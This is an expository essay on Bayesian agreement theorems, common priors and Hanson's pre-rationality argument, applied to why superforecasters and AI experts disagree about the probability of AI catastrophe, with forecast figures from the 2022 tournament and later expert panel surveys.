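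Two people who update ideally can agree from the start and still learn from each other, so the process is unlike haggling towards the middle. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. It lands heads twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows whether they saw the same one. Each is then 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When the first person says so, the second becomes about 94% confident, because the first may have seen the other flip.

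All this works because each person can infer the evidence behind the other's number. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But the summary leaves a lot out. In Aumann's own illustration, two people toss the same coin in private, starting from the flat prior behind Laplace's rule. Someone who sees three heads in four tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who sees one head in one toss. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person had may reasonably prefer their own estimate. Aumann's theorem still implies that the two would eventually reach the same figure, but only if they also share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to have. Forecasters who read "20%" from a stranger are in a worse position, because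 they don't know what kinds of evidence the stranger might have had.

### Morris, Gul and Aumann

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, the economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why economists accepted that preferences differ from person to person but did not accept the same of probabilities. In the standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, both are derived from each person's own choices.

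One answer is that a probability, unlike a taste for pears, is about something outside the person who holds it, so evidence can count for or against it. This explains why people with different priors ought to listen to each other, but not why they should have started with the same prior.

Morris also used Aumann's theorem to argue against the common prior assumption. If people had common priors, they could never disagree publicly, however different their information. But apparently rational people disagree publicly all the time. An assumption that rules this out, he concluded, will fail to explain important features of the world. Aumann had anticipated this argument in 1976. He granted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, and that this might count against Harsanyi. He didn't think it settled the matter, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic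 biases or of ignoring unpleasant information. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could easily have had such suspicions about one another.

Another objection is that the common prior may not refer to anything. Aumann argued in 1987 that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must accept a certain kind of equilibrium in games, and his argument needed a common prior. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that such a model can be read in two ways, neither of which supports the conclusion. The model may simply record what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. The "prior stage" is then a bookkeeping device, and an assumption about it has no clear meaning. Or the model may describe a real earlier time, before anyone had learned anything. Gul called that reading distinctively non-Bayesian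 and found the common prior assumption problematic under it too. Hellman raises the related worry that there was never a first moment when everybody had the same information, since people take in different things from birth. Doubts about whether anyone has ever held an ur-prior support the same objection.

Aumann published a reply in 1998. Hanson (2006) summarises Aumann's position as the view that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the prior stage ever took place, because the assumption expresses a single standard for how information should bear on everyone's beliefs. Hanson himself argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must share them.

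This answers Gul's objection better than it answers Morris's, because a rational standard need not be a belief that anyone held at an earlier time. But subjective Bayesians reject the claim that there is only one rational standard, and in his reply Aumann asserts it more than he argues for it.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, responded more technically to Gul's objection, which had circulated before he published it. They characterised local versions of the assumption that don't depend on an earlier stage. If that can be done, one can at least ask whether a group's beliefs fit a common prior without supposing that its members were ever together in a state of no information.

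Modellers also assume a common prior for a less principled reason. If they could give each person any prior, they could easily explain nearly any behaviour by choosing priors to suit. Hellman mentions the complaint that "anything can happen" without a common prior and sets out to show that it is exaggerated. Still, assuming a common prior makes it clearer how a model's results depend on its other assumptions. That is a reasonable justification for using one in a theory of auctions, but it doesn't show that people forecasting AI share a prior.

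### People who share a prior and still disagree

Morris infers different priors from public disagreement. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2014) showed in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that this inference can fail. Besides the three premises in his statement of the theorem, Aumann's proof needs several background conditions to be common knowledge: which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that both know what they know, and that neither has learned anything false. Lederman constructed cases in which one of these conditions is not common knowledge and people who share a prior disagree openly.

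In one case there are six states and two people, whom Lederman calls Evens and Odds. Each states the probability that the state is an even number. Evens has a uniform prior and learns whether the state is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, so she always says 1/2. Odds learns whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. In states 1 to 3 he has the same uniform prior as Evens, so he says 1/3. In states 4 to 6 he would have had a prior that gave state 5 four times the weight of any other state. After learning {4,5,6}, he would have given states 4 and 6 a combined probability of 2/6, so he would again have said 1/3. Both people therefore know, and know that the other knows, that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3.

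Suppose the true state is 1. Odds and Evens have the same prior, and both know it. But Odds can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens couldn't rule out state 4, where Odds would have a different prior. So Odds doesn't know that Evens knows they share a prior, and this is enough to sustain their disagreement.

The theorem can fail even when it is common knowledge that two people share a prior. In another of Lederman's examples, two people have this common knowledge but still openly settle on probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, because it isn't common knowledge which prior they share. In a third, everyone knows which prior it is and both people update correctly, but they still settle on 1/3 and 1/2 because one of them would have updated incorrectly if she had learned something else.

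Lederman admits that the finite examples feel artificial, but they relax conditions that real people hardly ever meet. Scientists with the same training might well know that they share a prior without being able to say exactly what it is, and he says he isn't certain what probability a uniquely rational prior would give to a claim about the physics of spacetime. It would be remarkable if two people forecasting AI catastrophe had common knowledge of each other's priors over everything relevant, or common knowledge that neither would ever botch an update. So when a long public argument about AI changes neither side's view, Aumann's theorem doesn't justify concluding that their priors differ.

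### What differing priors make possible

Even if present disagreement doesn't prove that priors differ, the existence of a certain kind of bet would. Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg independently proved this result. As Hellman explains it, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which each person would expect to profit whatever they had learned.

Suppose two people share a prior and bet against each other, so that one wins what the other loses. The first person's expected winnings, averaged over the situations they might find themselves in using the common prior, equal the bet's expected value under that prior. The second person's average is the negative of this, so the two averages can't both be positive. Conversely, suppose they have no common prior. One set contains every prior that would have led the first person to the beliefs they would hold in each situation, and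 another set contains the same for the second person. A common prior would belong to both sets, so the sets don't overlap. A flat boundary then separates them, and the numbers that define the boundary are the stakes of a bet that both would welcome.

After their second conversation, for example, Bob values a ticket that pays $12 if the event is true at $4, and Carly values it at $6. If he sells it to her for $5, each expects to gain a dollar. No such bet was possible when they shared a prior, because they agreed on the ticket's value by the end of their conversation.

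The policymaker could try this test on her forecasters. A ticket paying $100 in the event of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is worth 10 cents to the sceptic and $20 to the concerned forecaster, so at $5 the sceptic should be willing to sell and the concerned forecaster to buy. But the test doesn't work for this outcome, the one that matters most, because nobody could expect to collect. Even for ordinary outcomes, the test is less clear-cut than it looks. With a common prior, the other side's eagerness to bet is itself evidence, and once it is common knowledge that both want to trade, their valuations become equal and the trade falls through. Yet people in real markets trade on an enormous scale. Hellman reports the view that differences in information alone can't account for this, but lists other possible causes besides different priors, such as attitudes to risk, limits on people's reasoning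 and errors in communication.

Hellman worked out how large an open disagreement can be when priors differ. Many different priors would give a person the same posteriors, so the distance between two people's priors means little until we know which ones to compare, and he found a way to pair them. In the earlier example with four states, one person learns {1,2} or {3,4}, the other learns {1,3} or {2,4}, and the event is true in states 1 and 4. If the first person's prior stays at a quarter for each state but the second person's changes to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the first person always says 50% and the second always says 60%. The second person's answer is 60% because either set they might learn has a total probability of 0.5, of which 0.3 belongs to the state where the event is true.

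To find the partner of the first person's prior, keep the total probability it gives to each thing the second person might learn, here one half and one half. Then divide each half as the second person would, 60 to 40 in favour of the state that makes the event true. The result is 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Carrying out the same operation in the other direction leads back to the four quarters. Hellman calls two priors that lead to each other in this way a balanced pair, and he proved that there is always exactly one such pair, provided that the two people's information doesn't split the states into separate groups. If p₁ and p₂ are the paired priors and q₁ and q₂ are posteriors that have become common knowledge, then for any event A

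|q₁ − q₂| = |p₁(A) − p₂(A)|

In the example, the paired priors give the event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the open disagreement is exactly ten percentage points. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the paired priors are the same. If the paired priors give an event the same probability, the two people can't openly disagree about that event, even though their priors differ on other events.

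These two people will keep stating 50% and 60% indefinitely because their priors differ. But if the state is 1 and they tell each other what they saw, both will know that the event is true and they will no longer disagree. So people can permanently state different probabilities even when they have evidence that would bring them to agree if they shared it. This is a concern for any forecasting exercise in which people exchange only numbers.

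### What a table of forecasts leaves open

Hellman's formula needs posteriors that are common knowledge, and a finite series of questions about beliefs may not be enough to rule out a common prior. We could ask each forecaster for a probability, then for a guess at the others' probabilities, then for a guess at the others' guesses, and so on. Lipman (2003) proved in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that the answers will always fit a common prior, however many levels we ask about, if the model has finitely many states and nobody rules out something that another person thinks possible. For any such model and any finite level, there is another model that has a common prior and matches the first in everything people believe about each other's beliefs up to that level.

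His example begins with two people who have no private information and whose priors for an event are 2/3 and 1/3. A model with a common prior can imitate them by including several copies of each state and having the two people learn different things about which copy is real. Matching their beliefs about the event and about each other's beliefs takes eight equally likely states, with the event true in T1 to T4 and false in F1 to F4.

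| | What they might learn | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| First person | {T1, T2, F1} | 2/3 |
| | {T3, T4, F2} | 2/3 |
| | {F3, F4} | 0 |
| Second person | {T1, F1, F2} | 1/3 |
| | {T2, F3, F4} | 1/3 |
| | {T3, T4} | 1 |

If the true state is T1, the first person says 2/3 and is certain that the second says 1/3, and the second is equally certain about the first. A survey that asked each person for their own figure and the other's would get the same answers as it would from the original pair. The two cases differ at the next level, where neither person can be sure that the other knows their figure. Matching each further level doubles the number of copies needed, and matching ten levels takes 2,048 states.

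In both versions, the two people seem stuck in disagreement for the first two rounds, and the versions differ only from the third round on. The original pair would keep saying 2/3 and 1/3 forever. The pair with the common prior would also start by announcing 2/3 and 1/3, which rules out F3, F4, T3 and T4. They would then repeat those figures, which rules out T2 and F2, because by then the second person would have been certain in T2 and the first person would have been certain in F2. Only T1 and F1 remain, so both would say 1/2 in the third round.

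Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any written record of such a conversation could come from perfectly rational people with a common prior. Two people might both say 1/4 several times and then both move to 3/4, or one might keep repeating the same number while the other's keeps changing. The only exception is a record in which one person announces 0% or 100% and the other doesn't immediately give the same number. If we treat the opening and closing medians from the adversarial collaboration as the start of a dialogue between two people, they are compatible with a common prior, and they would be even if the gap had doubled.

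The two groups may still have different priors. The matching models rely on invented private information, so anyone who uses one to explain a real disagreement has to say what that information might be, which is harder after eight weeks of shared reading and argument. Lipman cautions that matching beliefs doesn't mean matching behaviour, and that situations without a common prior remain worth studying. Hellman held the states and the information fixed instead of adding copies, and found that a common prior is extremely rare outside one special class of models. The numbers alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from different priors or different information, so anyone who says that AI forecasters have different priors needs other evidence, such as what each forecaster had read and how far they thought it should change a person's view.

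Matching estimates are also poor evidence that priors are the same. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) proves an agreement theorem that replaces the common prior with a weaker condition, local consistency, and illustrates it with four states, a, b, c and d. One person's prior is divided evenly between a and b, and the other's evenly between c and d, so each gives no chance to the states the other considers possible. When both learn that the state is a or b, they each give those two states a probability of 1/2, because the second person would also split them evenly if c and d were ruled out. Similarly, two forecasters who both give a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe may have started from very different priors, and their estimates could diverge after the next piece of news.

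## Should learning where your prior came from make you give it up?

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagines a woman who is strongly convinced that fleas sing and then learns that an experiment physically altered her brain to give her odd beliefs. She might well think it irrational to keep believing that fleas sing. Hanson argues that ordinary differences between people's priors face a similar challenge, because they usually come from processes unrelated to what is true.

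If he is right, people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. Unlike Aumann, he defends the common prior assumption by requiring only that each person's own beliefs be consistent with one another.

### A model in which priors can vary

In a standard model such as Aumann's, each person's prior is the same in every state, so nobody can be unsure about anyone's prior or say how likely they were to have received a different one. Hanson removes this limit by having each state specify both what the world is like and who has which prior.

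In his main example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed, and so finite. They attribute the disagreement to their priors. Call them Anna and Ben, and suppose only two priors are possible. Anna's makes an open universe 80% likely, and Ben's makes it 20% likely. The larger model has eight states, because the universe can be open or closed and there are four ways to assign the two priors to Anna and Ben.

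Each astronomer also has a pre-prior, a probability distribution over those eight states. It describes what the astronomer would consider reasonable to believe before learning who had which prior, including how genes or upbringing might make a person favour one kind of universe. Neither astronomer was ever in that position, and Hanson uses the pre-prior only to represent counterfactual beliefs. Anna's pre-prior may differ from Ben's.

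He then requires the two levels to fit together. If Anna conditions her pre-prior on a particular assignment of priors, she should get the same probabilities as in the prior that the assignment gives her. If q is her pre-prior, p₁ is the prior she receives and p₂ is the one Ben receives, then for any event E in the ordinary world

q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. For the astronomers it fixes the following probabilities.

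| Anna's prior for an open universe | Ben's prior | Probability of an open universe in Anna's pre-prior, given this assignment | The same in Ben's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Anna must therefore believe that an open universe would have been less likely in the situations where she had the 20% prior. She must also believe that once she knows her own prior, she can learn nothing more about the universe from Ben's. Ben must believe the reverse. Twelve years later, in the post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarised this attitude as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

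Now suppose Anna thinks that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whether the universe is open or closed. Learning of a swap would then tell her nothing about the universe, so her probabilities in the second and third rows should be equal. Pre-rationality makes one of them 80% and the other 20%. More generally, if E is just as likely when Anna has prior P and Ben has P′ as it is when they have each other's, then

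P(E) = q(E | P, P′) = q(E | P′, P) = P′(E)

The first and last steps apply pre-rationality, and the middle step relies on the assumption that the swap makes no difference to E. So the two priors must agree about E.

Most people would accept that assumption in the case of genetics. Suppose two sisters each had an equal chance, independently, of inheriting a gene for optimism from their mother or one for pessimism from their father. One inherited optimism and gives a new business a 30% chance of surviving, while the other inherited pessimism and gives it 10%. Mendel's rules apply equally to both, and nobody is more likely to inherit optimism when businesses are going to do well. The optimistic sister therefore cannot be pre-rational if she accepts Mendel's rules and lets the gene affect her prior. Hanson allows that a prior might depend on the average attitude of the species, but this wouldn't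 justify differences between people.

He makes the same argument about culture. Children pick up attitudes by copying the adults around them, and standard theories give little reason to think that some children are better at copying the true ones. If a child does learn more from the same surroundings, the model should represent this as extra information, without changing her prior.

People learn about Mendelian genetics only after they already have beliefs, but this doesn't affect the result. Hanson conditions both sides of the equation on B, whatever a person has since learned about the origins of priors, and the same conclusions follow. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson raises the underlying worry without the formalism. He asks what justifies people in favouring their own prior when, for all they know, it was switched with someone else's at birth.

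### Why should anyone be pre-rational?

Hanson's case for the condition rests mostly on examples. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines that someone put a probe into a person's brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed her prior. She would probably want to reverse the change, so some origins of priors seem less rational than others. Economists with no stake in Hanson's condition also find consistency too weak a test of rationality. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) argue that economics needs a theory of how people form and justify beliefs, because in practice economists call some internally consistent beliefs irrational.

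But the victim of the probe had an earlier prior, and she can go back to it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked about an agent that never had one. Abram Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018) describes the example, in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Pre-rationality requires the robot's pre-prior to make heads on the next toss two-thirds likely if the programmer's coin landed one way and one-third likely if it landed the other. But the robot knows that the programmer's coin has no effect on later tosses, so its probability of heads must be the same in both cases. No pre-prior can meet both requirements.

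The robot breaks no ordinary law of probability. It can conclude that it was lucky, and that a different toss would have left it with a mistaken prior. Hanson suggested that someone whose prior conflicts with a reasonable pre-prior should change the prior to fit. Wei Dai answered that the robot would end up with the same prior, because its pre-prior also assigns heads a probability of two-thirds.

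The weak point of the argument is that pre-rationality applies to the priors Anna might have had as well as to the one she has. If it applied only to her actual prior, she could say that an open universe is 80% likely however nature assigned the priors, and that she would have been wrong if she had received Ben's. She could then accept that the process treated them alike and still keep her 80%. Hanson has acknowledged that, by his definition, someone who reasonably believes that a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational. This counts against the definition. But Anna's position is also uncomfortable, because her only reason for thinking that a process unrelated to the truth happened to give her the better prior is that prior itself.

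Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot, but doesn't know how it should correct its prior. People are supposed to become pre-rational by conditioning on B, the facts about their origins, but Hanson doesn't say what sort of prior would lead them to correct it when they learn those facts. In an example Demski gives where the correction works, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored beliefs, but its designer has written those beliefs so that, if the damage is small, evidence of a hit leads the robot to repair them. Wei Dai's robot has no such provision. Demski is also puzzled about why a rule about pre-priors should persuade an agent that doesn't have one, though people do seem to find the argument relevant to themselves.

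Wei Dai took the condition to imply that whatever created a person was itself rational. Hanson replied that the condition doesn't depend much on having a rational creator, and that the point is to take account of the information in how one was created. In a comment on Demski's post, he also answered the complaint that he hadn't explained how to become pre-rational. He said he was offering one more constraint on rational belief, and that a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point was too much to ask. Demski agreed that it was too early to demand one and compared the paper to John Nash's first account of equilibrium in games, which didn't explain how players would reach it. Game theorists later found that Nash equilibrium is hard to reach in general, and Demski takes this as a sign that its assumptions are too strong. If attempts to explain how anyone becomes pre-rational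 keep failing, that would similarly count against Hanson's condition.

Another objection is that a pre-rational person might have to give up her individual values along with her individual prior, because the genetic lottery also affects what people want. Wei Dai regarded this as a reason to doubt the whole idea. Hanson answers that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't vary when only the believer varies, whereas values are about the person. Demski likewise finds it reasonable to average beliefs, but not values, with someone after learning that the difference is due to genetic chance. Demski also notes that the line between beliefs and values is somewhat fuzzy.

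Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, holds a position close to the robot's. As Demski reports it, every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so a person need not abandon a prior just because a biased process produced it. The reasoning people use to judge where a prior came from also came from somewhere, and they can't suspend all of it at once. But anyone can use this defence, including the believer in singing fleas.

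### Which common prior?

If the policymaker's two forecasters accept Hanson's argument, treat their probabilities as priors, and agree that each could just as easily have ended up with the other's by chance, pre-rationality requires them to share a single prior for an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't determine which one. They could both adopt 0.1%, both adopt 20%, or both adopt an average, such as the arithmetic mean of about 10% or the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 1.6%.

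A commenter under Demski's post tested the idea of averaging people's priors with an extreme case. At birth, each person rolls a die for every claim and divides the result by ten to get a prior, so the average prior for any claim is 0.35. The commenter saw no reason to exchange one worthless prior for another. Demski replied that averaging removes the random variation and so reduces the expected squared error. The error falls from about 0.152 to 0.123 for a false claim, and from about 0.452 to 0.423 for a true one. This gain is small, and 0.35 is still far too high a prior for "I will win the lottery".

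The forecasters would also have to decide whose priors to average. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that two people who accept that each could have been someone else may still have different priors. Alice might count every human among the people she could have been, while Bob counts only those able to follow Bayesian reasoning. Choosing whom to include therefore raises the same reference-class problem that already made it hard to find a base rate for AI.

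A more ambitious proposal would identify the right prior directly. Aaronson discusses the universal prior as a candidate. It comes from the mathematics of computation and gives more weight to possibilities that a short computer program can generate. He finds it mathematically interesting but doesn't think it can serve as the right prior. One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language.

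### One rational response, or several?

Philosophers debate a more general version of the question, which is whether a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. Uniqueness is the view that it does, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes permits more than one. If uniqueness is true, only one prior is rational, so the common prior follows without Hanson's argument. His argument matters most to permissivists, because it might require them to agree on a prior even though permissivism doesn't.

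The main argument for uniqueness, from the philosopher Roger White, is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the same evidence allowed a juror to think the defendant either guilty or innocent, she could do just as well by taking a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random, and nobody thinks a juror should decide that way. The pill closely resembles Hanson's brain probe, but White's argument concerns what the evidence supports, while Hanson's concerns whether a person's beliefs about her own origins fit with her other beliefs.

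Permissivists often reply by appealing to epistemic standards, or ways of weighing evidence. Two forecasters might reasonably differ over how far to trust a long record of slow change when it conflicts with an argument about how a new technology works. Each can see her conclusion as the one her standards support, so it doesn't seem arbitrary to her. Savage allowed for such differences in his theory of rational choice, writing that his view of probability didn't rule out two reasonable people having different degrees of confidence on the same evidence (quoted in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, 2015).

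Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that permissivism removes some worries about irrelevant influences, such as learning that you hold a belief because of the community you grew up in or the school you attended. If the evidence permits more than one view, discovering that upbringing led someone to one of them doesn't show that she reasoned badly. But upbringing also shapes standards, so someone disturbed by its influence on her beliefs may be just as disturbed to learn that it worked through her standards.

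This defence is of little use to the policymaker. Permissivism might show that both of her forecasters are rational, but she wants to know which probability is closer to the truth. A view can be permissible and still come from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was accurate.

### Where AI forecasters come from

AI forecasters on each side can give an unflattering account of how the other side formed its views. Skeptics can say of the concerned group that people who already find AI frightening choose to work on it, and those who find the arguments silly leave. In the large 2022 tournament on existential risk, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

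Selection of this kind can make a field lopsided even if evidence plays no part. If one person in ten starts out giving AI catastrophe a 20% chance, everyone else gives it 0.1%, and the worried people are fifty times as likely to enter the field, then about 85% of the field will be worried, whatever the true risk.

Superforecasters were selected differently, for their accuracy on short-range questions, and most things change little over a few months or years. Suppose a tournament asks a hundred questions about whether something will change, and ten of the changes happen. A forecaster who gives every change a 10% chance has an average squared error of 0.09, while one who gives every change 25% has an error of about 0.11. The tournament therefore selects the first forecaster. If forty of the changes had happened, the second would have won, with an error of 0.26 against the first's 0.33. A strong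 expectation of little change may be correct about AI over the rest of the century, but forecasters who held it would have scored well on short-range questions either way.

Each side tends to explain only where the other's prior came from. A sceptic might say that the concerned group's 20% reflects who joins the field and conclude that the policymaker should use 0.1%. That conclusion follows only if the process behind the 0.1% was more sensitive to the truth than the process behind the 20%. Suppose an onlooker starts at 5% and treats the fact that each group holds its view as a separate piece of evidence.

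| How much likelier the concerned view is to arise if the danger is real | How much likelier the sceptical view is to arise if it is not | Onlooker's probability after learning of both views |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | Equally likely | 5% |
| Equally likely | 5 times | 1% |
| 5 times | Equally likely | 21% |
| 5 times | 5 times | 5% |

A story about selection succeeds if it shows that a group would be equally likely to hold its view whether or not the view was true. The onlooker then moves towards the other group only if that group's view has a more reliable origin. If the stories about both groups succeed, she stays at 5%, exactly as she would if both groups were good judges. She then has to defend her 5%, since its origin can be questioned too.

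Both sides can claim that their priors come from sources that track the truth to some extent. Tournaments probably also select for general skills, such as careful updating and resistance to exciting stories, which should help with questions about AI. People who work on AI have spent longer with the technical evidence. By Hanson's reasoning, though, that advantage is information, which they should be able to share. The advantage is also weaker for those who were worried before they began. A researcher who entered the field to build translation software and became alarmed by what she saw provides better evidence of danger than one who entered because she was already alarmed, but a survey that records only present views doesn't distinguish between them.

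Pre-rationality would require much more than partial tracking. A concerned forecaster would have to believe that AI would really have been safer in the situations where she had a sceptic's temperament, and a superforecaster would have to believe that it would have been more dangerous in those where he was more easily alarmed. These are odd beliefs, and few people on either side would say they held them. They can avoid this requirement by denying that reason demands pre-rationality, or by attributing their disagreement to evidence, since the probabilities they report already include years of experience. Otherwise, if Hanson's argument is right, both have to revise their views.

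People may mistake an ordinary effect of having a prior for a sign that theirs is the better one. In an experiment reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants whose priors differed from someone else's expected new information to move the other person towards their own prior. Up to a point this is correct Bayesian reasoning, although their expectations responded too weakly to the quality of the information. Suppose Anna gives an open universe a probability of 80%, Ben gives it 20%, and both await a telescope reading that will be right 75% of the time. Anna expects the reading to raise Ben's probability to about 31% on average, while Ben expects it to lower Anna's to about 69%. A concerned forecaster who feels sure that events will persuade the sceptics, and a sceptic who feels sure of the opposite, would each feel that way wherever their priors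 came from.

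## How far apart are forecasters on AI catastrophe?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is still the usual baseline for measuring disagreement about AI catastrophe. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI or another field related to existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that each group had its own claim to know about humanity's future.

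The tournament had four stages. Participants made individual forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both while working in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy on near-term questions. For 2050 and 2100, they rewarded participants who successfully predicted other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments.

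| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimates were about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. So the groups seem to have had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone, and to have differed mainly on how likely AI was to cause one. This comparison is rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

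The superforecasters' doubts were partly about whether advanced AI would arrive. In a separate survey, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% when they were told to assume that transformative AI or AGI would arrive by 2070. That was still a third of the experts' 3%, which did not depend on this assumption.

Months of discussion hardly narrowed these differences. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported minimal convergence. In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. They thought this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people seek confirmation of their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they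 noted that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The first pattern has a simpler explanation, though. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would naturally be alarmed about 2100 but not about the next two years.

The tournament also involved less discussion than its length suggests. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention across many of the 59 questions. Some participants later complained that many of their teammates barely took part, and one superforecaster thought the debate was mostly over after a couple of weeks. On its own, the tournament is weak evidence that argument can't change these forecasters' minds, although the eight-week collaboration in 2023, which dealt only with AI, changed its participants'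 views about as little.

The two groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the closing survey, they differed on how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on catastrophic risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

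### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project described in *Introducing LEAP*. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights the group's answers to represent the US population. Reweighting can correct for traits such as age, but probably not for a greater willingness to keep answering forecasting surveys.

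The panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

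| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100, from any cause, was 15% in the rapid-progress scenario. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

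To get a single probability from this table, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepts both medians for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with slow progress otherwise, gets 3.6%. Someone who accepts the same medians but gives rapid progress an 80% chance gets 8.4%. In a survey that asked only for the overall risk, their answers would differ by more than a factor of two, even though they agree on how dangerous each scenario is.

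In 2022, the AI experts' median was 12%. Those experts were AI specialists answering without a scenario, while the newer panel also includes economists and others, so the table does not show that experts have become less worried since then.

Wave 9 also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

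Superforecasters as a group evidently don't think AI will be harmless. Their odds for the smaller event differ from the experts' by a factor of only 1.4, compared with eight in the 2022 forecasts of extinction. One likely reason is that industrial accidents and cyberattacks have many precedents, so both groups can start from similar base rates. Those precedents help much less with extinction.

The next survey, Wave 10, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. It covered the benefits of AI and included no new catastrophe forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Experts therefore expect people to live ten years longer under rapid progress, even though they also see five times the risk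 of catastrophe in that scenario. These forecasts are compatible because someone can think long lives are the most likely result and still give mass death a 10% chance.

### The spread within each group

In the 2022 tournament, individuals differed far more than the two groups' medians did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000. Some people who gave the smallest numbers may simply have meant "no", but even the difference between 0.1% and 37% is large enough to change most decisions.

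People who work on existential risk disagree widely too. In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only summit on the subject estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. A quarter said about 14% or less, a quarter said about 50% or more, and the range was 5% to 95%. The odds at the upper quartile are about six times those at the lower one, roughly the same ratio as between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' odds of catastrophe in 2022.

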